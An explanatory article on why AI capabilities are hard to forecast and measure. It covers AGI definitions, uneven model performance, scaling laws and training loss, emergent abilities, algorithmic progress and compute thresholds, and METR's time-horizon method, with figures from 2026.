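# Uncertainty about AI capabilities and human interaction with AI as systems surpass human problem-solving

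## What it means for AI to surpass human problem-solving

It is hard to say what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do now, what they will be able to do later, and how people will deal with them. A capability is something a system can do under good conditions, which may be more than it usually does or more than its owner permits. Uncertainty about capabilities matters more now that some systems help solve problems that had defeated the best human specialists. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on November 20, 2026, which he had found by working with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, and mathematicians had been trying to prove it since 1859. Systems of the same generation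 still fail at much ordinary office work.

### How developers build and run a model

The systems at issue are mostly large language models, programs that take in text (and now usually images) and produce text. What a model does depends on its weights, billions of adjustable numbers that a training algorithm sets in stages.

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer collects a vast body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats the process on another stretch. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts and many skills that nobody programmed in. Few people expected the method to work so well. In *My Thoughts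 on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) recalls that around 2021 it seemed obvious to him that next-token prediction could not produce coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs.

Pre-training teaches a model to continue text, and a likely continuation is often a wrong answer. Reinforcement learning addresses this by rewarding results. In Carlini's example, the Chinese company DeepSeek made its r1 model by giving an earlier model many hard problems and training it to do more of whatever it had done when its answers were right and less of whatever it had done when they were wrong. This requires a way to check answers, such as an answer key or a set of software tests. Where checking is easy and reliable, a model can practice on an enormous scale.

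Developers can also have a model use more computation when it answers. A model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so it can do little when it must answer at once. Since late 2024, leading models have written out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which lets them try an approach, find the mistake and start again. This change produced a sudden jump in mathematics scores, which *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) presents as a warning against extrapolating from the earlier trend. The same model can succeed or fail on a problem depending on how much computation it may use, so what it can do depends on that amount as well as on its weights.

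Tools turn a model into an agent. A surrounding program gives the model a goal, and the model writes an action, such as a command to run or a web page to open. The program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then writes its next action. This repeats until the work is finished or the budget runs out. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship who tests new models before their release, describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny USB keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for this. From one prompt, the agent read the code of the two applications that control the keyboard, worked out how to color the keys and read the knob and joystick, and wrote six games.

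### Surpassing whom, at what, and with how much help

A claim that AI surpasses human problem-solving is incomplete unless it specifies which people AI is being compared with. Andrew Ng, then head of AI at the Chinese company Baidu, used a typical person as the standard in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now* (2016). His rule of thumb was that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes such a person less than a second of thought. The best expert is a much harder standard, and a team of experts with months to work is harder still. Even an entire profession can fail to solve a problem for generations, as mathematicians did when they worked on the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years without resolving it.

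An AI system can surpass people at a narrow or wide range of tasks, whether it is compared with average practitioners or the best ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, plays better than any person but can only play board games. Another system could outperform the average practitioner in every part of a field, or in nearly all intellectual work, without outperforming the best.

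AI results in mathematics also differ in how much human help the system had. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work on the Riemann proof, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 each came from a single prompt. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) takes this contrast from reporting by *Quanta Magazine*. The Riemann proof is the greater achievement, but an expert and a model produced it together, and it is unclear how far either would have got alone. The single-prompt results are clearer evidence of what a system can do by itself.

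### AGI and superintelligence

Two terms describe the broadest ways AI could surpass human problem-solving. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. The meaning of AGI in particular varies between writers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, collects the definitions in use, which require quite different levels of capability.

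| Definition | Yardstick | Range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Human level | Most economically valuable work |
| High-level machine intelligence, in some expert surveys | A typical human | Most human professions |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | The best professionals | Virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills |
| Cognitive equivalence | A well-educated adult | Ten domains of cognition, among them reasoning, memory and perception |
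| Transformative AI | None; it counts effects | Social change as large as the Industrial Revolution |

Only the cognitive-equivalence definition comes with a score. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed it, put GPT-4 at 27% of the way to AGI and GPT-5 at 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which tasks count or how many make up "most".

Whether Mollick considers Claude Fable 5.2 to be AGI depends on the definition he uses. He first defines AGI as AI that equals most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. This excludes physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, because computer tasks are only one part of them. By this standard, he calls the model "almost" AGI. If AGI must be able to run a business consistently on its own, he thinks the model is probably not there yet.

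Mollick tested the second definition by asking the agent for a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The agent screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. It proposed a service that would tell equipment sellers which park and water projects were getting money before bidding opened. Mollick would have been impressed to get the plan from a team of MBA students at the end of a semester. But he stopped before launch, partly because he feared the business would take customers' money and deliver poor work. His verdict of "not yet" is therefore a guess about a trial he did not run, whereas he could inspect the finished work behind his verdict of "almost."

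Such differences also affect forecasts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

### An uneven profile

Mollick calls current AI "jagged" because the same system is far better than people at one task and worse than them at a similar one. Its greatest lead over people is in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger one on November 20. The Riemann proof came out that day as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within a day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

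AI systems still fall short of human professionals on much paid work. Human judges rated Claude Fable 5.2's work at least as good as a paid professional's on 41.3% of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Even the best agent therefore falls short on nearly six projects in ten. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. In October, the leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's capability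 index, which combines scores on many tests into one number per model.

Part of the contrast comes from how people count. One success settles an open problem, however many attempts failed before it, while a freelance index records every failure. The rest probably comes from training. A proof is right or wrong and a program can check it, so a model can practice on proofs without limit. Whether a client would accept an architectural drawing or an animation is a matter of judgment, and judgments are slow and expensive to collect. Erdil also argues that people evolved very efficient machinery for seeing and moving, but nothing comparable for scientific reasoning, so machines may have the smallest gap to close in the work that people find most impressive. He wrote that in March 2025, when others were listing scientific skill among the things that protect a job from language models, and results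 in mathematics in 2026 have supported his argument.

The kinds of failure have also changed. Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The result covered 35 major works, and Mollick and other AI systems found no major errors in it. However, the first version was a joyless fifteen-week slog of web pages and tests, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. After Mollick complained, the system fixed each problem in minutes, but it had not identified the problems itself. He cannot tell whether the model's taste or his own instructions caused them.

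An AI would not match human workers just by scoring perfectly on freelance projects. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that the tasks in such benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) are well-defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs.

### Three unknowns

People who say the future of AI is uncertain may be unsure what systems will be able to do and when, what a given system will do in a given case, or how people and institutions will respond. Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others.

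Future AI abilities are hard to forecast partly because nobody has a complete list of them. Ng's 2016 article included a table of what AI could do and explained that almost all recent progress was of one type, in which software took an input, A, and quickly produced a simple response, B. For example, a photo tagger detected whether a picture contained people, and a speech recognizer turned audio into a transcript. This was an accurate description at the time. But Erdil observes that the table omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics, which were the most important abilities by 2025. A forecaster who extrapolated from every row would have predicted better photo tagging but missed nearly all the other progress.

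Ng acknowledged that a breakthrough might come, though he saw "no clear path" to one. His formula still applied, in a sense, since next-token prediction also maps an input to a simple response. But people could not tell from the form of the technology which abilities it would produce.

Erdil concludes that trends predict progress well on tasks AI already does passably, but poorly on tasks it cannot yet do. For the latter, he proposes reasoning from the human brain, which proves that a solution exists. He assumes that the computing needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's lies between what developers had already used, perhaps 10^26 to 10^30 operations, and an upper limit of 10^45 taken from evolution, with each factor of ten equally likely. Thousandfold growth in computing by 2030 would cover three of those 15 to 19 factors of ten, which gives a chance of about 20%. He halves this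 to 10% in case the model is wrong, then says the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computing. This method avoids the blind spot of Ng's table, but its answer depends heavily on the upper limit, and Erdil's is very loose.

Predicting what a finished system will do in a particular case is a separate problem, which would remain even if progress stopped. A success rate of 41.3% is measured across a set of projects, so a client with one project can learn little from it about whether the system will fail on a particular drawing or data analysis.

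Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it spreads into widely used products and when it measurably affects society. The last step was slow for electricity, which raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software can spread much faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

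More data would reduce some of this uncertainty. Repeated trials can show how reliable an agent is at a certain job, and the next few generations of models will show whether reinforcement learning keeps producing gains. Other parts of the uncertainty depend on decisions nobody has made yet. Carlini compares this to the American space program. NASA's share of the federal budget grew tenfold in the three years after 1958 and another fourfold in the next four, and twelve people walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. An observer in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected a lunar base to follow. Within a few years the agency's share had halved, and it never recovered. Better measurements of rockets would not have helped anyone predict this, because the cause was a change in what the country was willing to pay for.

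AI development also requires very large investments, and governments or companies could deliberately slow it. Alarming test results make a slowdown more likely, but they do not determine whether one happens. Sarma and colleagues therefore want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under a different level of investment or course of diplomacy. Two forecasters who agree on every technical point can still give timelines that are years apart because only one expects a slowdown.

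## Why training compute predicts loss better than skills

Many forecasts of AI start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is fairly easy to project a few years ahead because it depends mostly on chips, electricity and budgets. Sarma and colleagues consider it informative for forecasting, along with scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to a model's error. That error measures how well the model predicts text, so a forecaster who knows it exactly can still be badly wrong about whether the model will prove a theorem or finish a client's spreadsheet.

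### Loss and the power law

This error is called loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. The loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, 10% gives 2.30, and 100% gives zero. The tester averages these values over a long text that the developer kept out of training. Researchers also call the average cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

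In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical probability these models gave to the correct next token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats such a predictor as equivalent to a compressor, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. Pachocki thinks progress in compression is the key to understanding progress in AI.

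Loss falls with compute along a power law:

L = E + k / C^α

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, since a sentence can often continue in several reasonable ways. The constant k sets the scale, and the exponent α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks. With α = 0.15, close to the value that follows from DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study, each hundredfold increase in compute halves the removable part, L − E. Plotted against C on logarithmic axes, L − E is a straight line.

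Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the main use of these laws as deciding how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more training text. A fuller version therefore has a term for each:

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

N is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Researchers estimate E and the constants A, B, a and b from small training runs, then extrapolate to a large one. OpenAI did this before it finished GPT-4 and accurately predicted the final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, according to its 2023 technical report.

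The curve is smooth partly because loss is an average over a very large number of tokens. Suppose that a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem depends on one decisive token, and that a new model gives this token a probability of 90% where the old one gave it 1%. The new model can now solve the problem, but its average loss on the text is only 0.0045 lower, compared with a gap of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models can therefore gain thousands of skills abruptly, at different times, without a visible step in the average. Loss also falls as a model gradually gives the right answer a higher probability, even before the model produces that answer.

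Loss is an average over all tokens, so a comma counts as much as the decisive step in a proof, and most of what a user wants to know is left out. *Predictable artificial intelligence*, by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, illustrates the general problem with six imaginary self-driving systems that all have the same average performance, 62.5%. One fails mainly on winding roads and another mainly in fog, so a passenger can tell from the route or the weather when to avoid them. The failures of two others follow no simple pattern.

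Loss figures also depend on the test text and on how a model splits it into tokens. Anthropic's first Claude model has a loss of 0.313 on Anthropic's scale, far below GPT-4's 0.91 on OpenAI's, but this does not make it the better model. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company uses its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern about comparing even OpenAI's own models, because the company may not have corrected for the new way of splitting text that it introduced with GPT-4o.

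### How steady improvement can look like a sudden skill

Many useful tasks are long chains of steps in which one mistake spoils the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. A 50-step task therefore succeeds about 0.5% of the time when p is 0.9, 61% when p is 0.99, and 95% when p is 0.999.

| Reliability of each step | Average number of correct steps | Chance that all 50 are correct |
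|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

The middle column rises gently, while the last column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A tester who gave the task 20 times to each of three models, with step reliabilities of 90%, 95% and 99%, would probably see no successes from the first, one or two from the second and about twelve from the third. Each model makes fewer mistakes than the one before, but someone who looked only at finished tasks would conclude that the third had acquired a new skill.

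Real tasks are more complicated, because steps differ in difficulty and a capable agent can notice and fix a mistake. Fixing mistakes strengthens the effect. If an agent fixes half of its errors, its reliability per step rises from 90% to 95% and its success rate on the whole task rises about fifteenfold.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about such jumps for years. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In one example, GPT-3 models scored near zero on short arithmetic problems while compute grew by several factors of ten, and then scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. The paper gathered dozens of similar cases, and many readers took them as a reason to expect surprises,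 including dangerous ones, from larger models.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that apparent sudden jumps in models' skills result from the choice of metric. They examined claimed cases of emergence in a large collection of tests and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model rates the correct option highest. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many digits it got wrong, the jump became a steady improvement. They also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough metric.

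Their argument explains the shape of many curves, including the one in the 50-step example, but it is less helpful to a forecaster. Someone who uses the arithmetic needs every digit to be right, so the harsh metric is often the one that matters. The forecaster also has to find a smoother metric in advance, and small errors in extrapolating it grow large. In the 50-step task, 98% reliability per step gives a 36% chance of success and 99% gives 61%, so an error of one percentage point in the forecast for each step becomes an error of about 25 points in the forecast for the task.

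### Predicting particular tasks from scale

Later research has found that only some benchmarks follow scale closely. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reviewed existing data on how task performance changes as loss falls, and found a close fit to a simple law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could completely change the trend.

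Some forecasters predict benchmark scores through an intermediate measure of general ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on past data. One-step methods predict a benchmark score directly from an input such as compute or release date. Two-step methods first predict a measure of a model's general ability, such as its Elo rating (a chess-style ranking, here based on people's votes between pairs of answers), and then predict the benchmark score from that. The paper's own forecasts use release date rather than compute to predict Elo rating, and then use Elo rating to predict the benchmark score. Release date reflects everything that developers improve over time, including things that no one outside the company can measure, but this approach works only as long as they keep improving them at the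 same rate.

OpenAI's loss figures show how little a forecaster could have predicted about capabilities from the loss curve beforehand. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. According to overfeed.news, Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Researchers can test this prediction with later models, but it does not specify which capabilities will appear.

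Loss is still informative about ability. Raschka is fascinated by how well it tracks the performance that people perceive in practice. Among Anthropic's strongest models of 2026, a lower loss usually goes with a higher score on the company's own version of Epoch's capability index. But the gain in score for a given fall in loss varies. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's figures, lists a gain of 4.7 index points between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for a fall in loss of 0.002. An unreleased model from November 2026 gained 6.9 points over Fable 5.2 with a fall in loss six times as large.

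### What breaks an extrapolation

A scaling law describes the effect of repeating the same method at a larger size. Developers keep changing the method, and the largest recent change was reasoning trained by reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a property of the raw model before that stage. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and the first author of a 2020 paper that made scaling laws well known. He was replying to Pachocki's proposal that companies use loss to limit how fast they advance. His main evidence is a comparison of models with nearly equal losses. The figures below come from 机器之心.

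| Model | Loss on its developer's own scale | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Loss hardly changed from GPT-4o to o3, but the index rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum. A forecaster who knew in early 2024 exactly how OpenAI's loss would change over the next two years would have predicted almost no progress. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from later stages of training.

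The timing of such a change is also hard to predict. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a series begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes that the index for the best available models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Only OpenAI's models drove that acceleration. Progress in Anthropic's models accelerated by a similar factor only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that the same technique had arrived there later. If so, anyone who fitted a straight line to one company's results risked missing a change that had already happened at another.

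Using more compute at answer time causes a similar problem, because C in the power law includes only training compute. This affects even the scores in the table. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, so comparisons between the two companies' models are only approximate.

A model's skills also depend on the tools around it. In Raschka's description, pre-training supplies knowledge, later training gives the model access to it, and the surrounding program lets the model apply it. A program that runs the model's code and returns the error messages can make each step more reliable without changing the model's weights. In a 50-step task, that could be enough for a model that almost always failed to succeed often.

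Limits on data could have the opposite effect and slow the fall in loss. A developer with no new text must hold D constant in the second formula. Making the model larger then shrinks A / N^a toward zero but leaves B / D^b unchanged, so the loss levels off at E + B / D^b. Developers can train on the same text again, which helps less with each repetition, or have models generate new text. Either way, the training conditions differ from those under which researchers fitted the original law, which is why Weng treats the data-limited case separately.

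### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Even loss has not fallen at a steady rate. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analyzed Pachocki's figures for METR, an organization that tests AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The capability index did not speed up as much.

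In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers an ordinary explanation for the break, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, with plenty of computing power available. He does not claim to know this is true, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, outsiders cannot tell how much of the drop came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

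Forecasters use a quantity called effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with half the operations, each operation counts double. Effective compute is m × C, where C is the training compute used and m is how many times as much compute the old method would have needed.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year and 2.8 × 10^24 the year after. If developers also used four times as much compute each year, effective compute would grow 24-fold a year. Algorithms would account for slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale.

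A single multiplier is a simplification, because some improvements work better in larger models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token, might save about 10% in a training run of 10^20 operations but make a run of 10^25 operations four times as efficient. A researcher who tested it only on small models would dismiss it. Part of the historical gain may have depended on compute growing at the same time, so a forecaster who assumes flat compute should not simply assume the sixfold rate will continue.

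In December 2026, Kaplan gave algorithms an even larger role, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. These counts include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that backslashN (2026) cites in *backslashN's Shortform*. Outside estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

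The word "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, pointed out in a reply to backslashN that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more without contradicting the statement. He had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. He now thinks it may have used the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips rather than 50,000, and that the models may have about 450 billion active weights rather than 650 billion.

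These errors carry over into estimates of algorithmic progress. If an outsider knows how capable a model is but overestimates its compute by a factor of four, they will underestimate the efficiency of its algorithms by the same factor. The effect on the estimated yearly rate of progress is less clear. If earlier compute estimates were too high by a similar proportion, the rate is still about right. If the error has grown, algorithms have been improving faster than the published rate.

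### What this does to forecasts based on compute

To make a compute-based forecast, a forecaster projects spending, converts it into operations, multiplies by algorithmic gains, and assumes that a capability arrives at some amount of effective compute. Hardware trends support the first two steps quite well. The third step depends on research that has not happened yet, and the last depends on the unstable relation between loss and skill. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates for AGI from such models fall in the 2030s. They also warn that the influential models have not been independently validated.

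Kaplan's figures make these forecasts less certain and, on balance, suggest earlier dates. If a model can reach the frontier with fewer operations than outsiders thought, a forecast based on when somebody can afford a certain training run will tend to be too late. The figures also weaken a common argument for a slowdown, that companies will run short of money or electricity for ever larger runs. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 operations in any single run if research productivity keeps rising.

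Erdil estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly 10^24 over the first 30 years of life. A model trained with just under 10^26 operations has used about a hundred times as much compute. By this rough estimate, current models fall short of people because their algorithms are worse, and the amount of compute in the final training run is a poor guide to when researchers will find better ones.

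Finding algorithmic improvements still takes compute. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need huge amounts for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. A shortage of chips would therefore slow algorithmic progress too, even if no single training run came close to using all the available chips. This suggests that forecasters should follow a company's total computing power more closely than the size of its largest training run, but outsiders have trouble estimating either.

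Lawmakers also rely on the size of single runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for their frontier model rules at 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心, and Anthropic has been asking since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25. BackslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring compute may fail for the same reason. Nesov is less pessimistic. He argues that if Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and the newest methods are three times as efficient, a model of that strength still takes 10^26. But if efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of ten in about 15 months.

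## Measuring systems that outgrow their tests

The amount of compute used to train a model leaves much uncertain about its skills, so people have to test the model to learn what it can do. Many tests soon become too easy. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra lists scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (unfamiliar puzzle games), and 100% on ExploitBench (a cybersecurity test). These benchmarks are saturated, meaning that systems score so near the top that the results no longer distinguish between them. A much stronger successor could gain at most two percentage points on FrontierMath Tier 4 and none on ExploitBench.

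Researchers have built two measures that should keep working after individual tests saturate. METR's time horizon measures a model's ability in human working time. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, so harder ones can still distinguish models as easier ones saturate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Training a classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, according to The Decoder, and training an image model that withstands attempts to fool it takes about four hours.

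METR pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agent, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. A program checks whether each attempt succeeded. The task length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

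The agent attempts each task about six times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. METR (2026) gives the formula in an analysis of its own modeling choices, and it can be rearranged as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR fits h and β separately for each model to match its passes and failures as closely as possible. Plotted against the logarithm of t, p follows a falling, S-shaped logistic curve. When t equals h, the term (t / h)^β is 1 and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

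Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model has an 82% chance on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 48-hour task, and its 80% horizon is 71 minutes. If β were 1, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be three hours, but the 50% horizon would still be 12 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent with that horizon may also have much more or less than a 50% chance of success on a particular 12-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew it would often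 be faster.

Many users need more than 80% reliability, but METR does not publish a time horizon for 99% reliability. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

### Why the newest estimates are so wide

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and withheld it from general release. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and its 80% horizon at about three hours.

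METR estimates such an interval by drawing random samples from its tasks and attempts, refitting the curve to each sample, and measuring how much the results vary. For a weaker model, many tasks are shorter than the horizon and many are longer. But The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30. For a strong model, a sample that omits a few of the hardest tasks contains few failures, so the fitted horizon can be far longer than the longest task. The upper limit is therefore much farther from the estimate than the lower one. METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

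The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6 in February. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR also recalculated the estimate under several other assumptions.

| Version of the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 12 hours |
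| Every human time capped at 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 hours 11 minutes |

Extra successes on short tasks can reduce a model's 50% horizon. The standard curve gives a strong model an almost perfect chance on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve also falls more slowly on long tasks, which raises the 50% horizon. When METR removed those failures, the 50% horizon fell by a quarter and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

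The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human times. Some tasks probably seem long partly because their times are overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

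Excluding human failures has the opposite effect. METR averages the times of successful attempts only, so a task that most people failed can appear shorter than it should. When ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

### How fast the horizon is growing

METR's original chart, published in March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The doubling time for the whole period remained 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

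A horizon of 16 hours would grow in one year to about 58 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 110 hours if it doubled every 131 days and 275 hours if it doubled every 89 days. The estimated doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. On the older set, it was 165 days since 2023. The new set cut the estimated horizon for one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised the one for GPT-5 from 138 minutes to 214, which made the trend line between them steeper.

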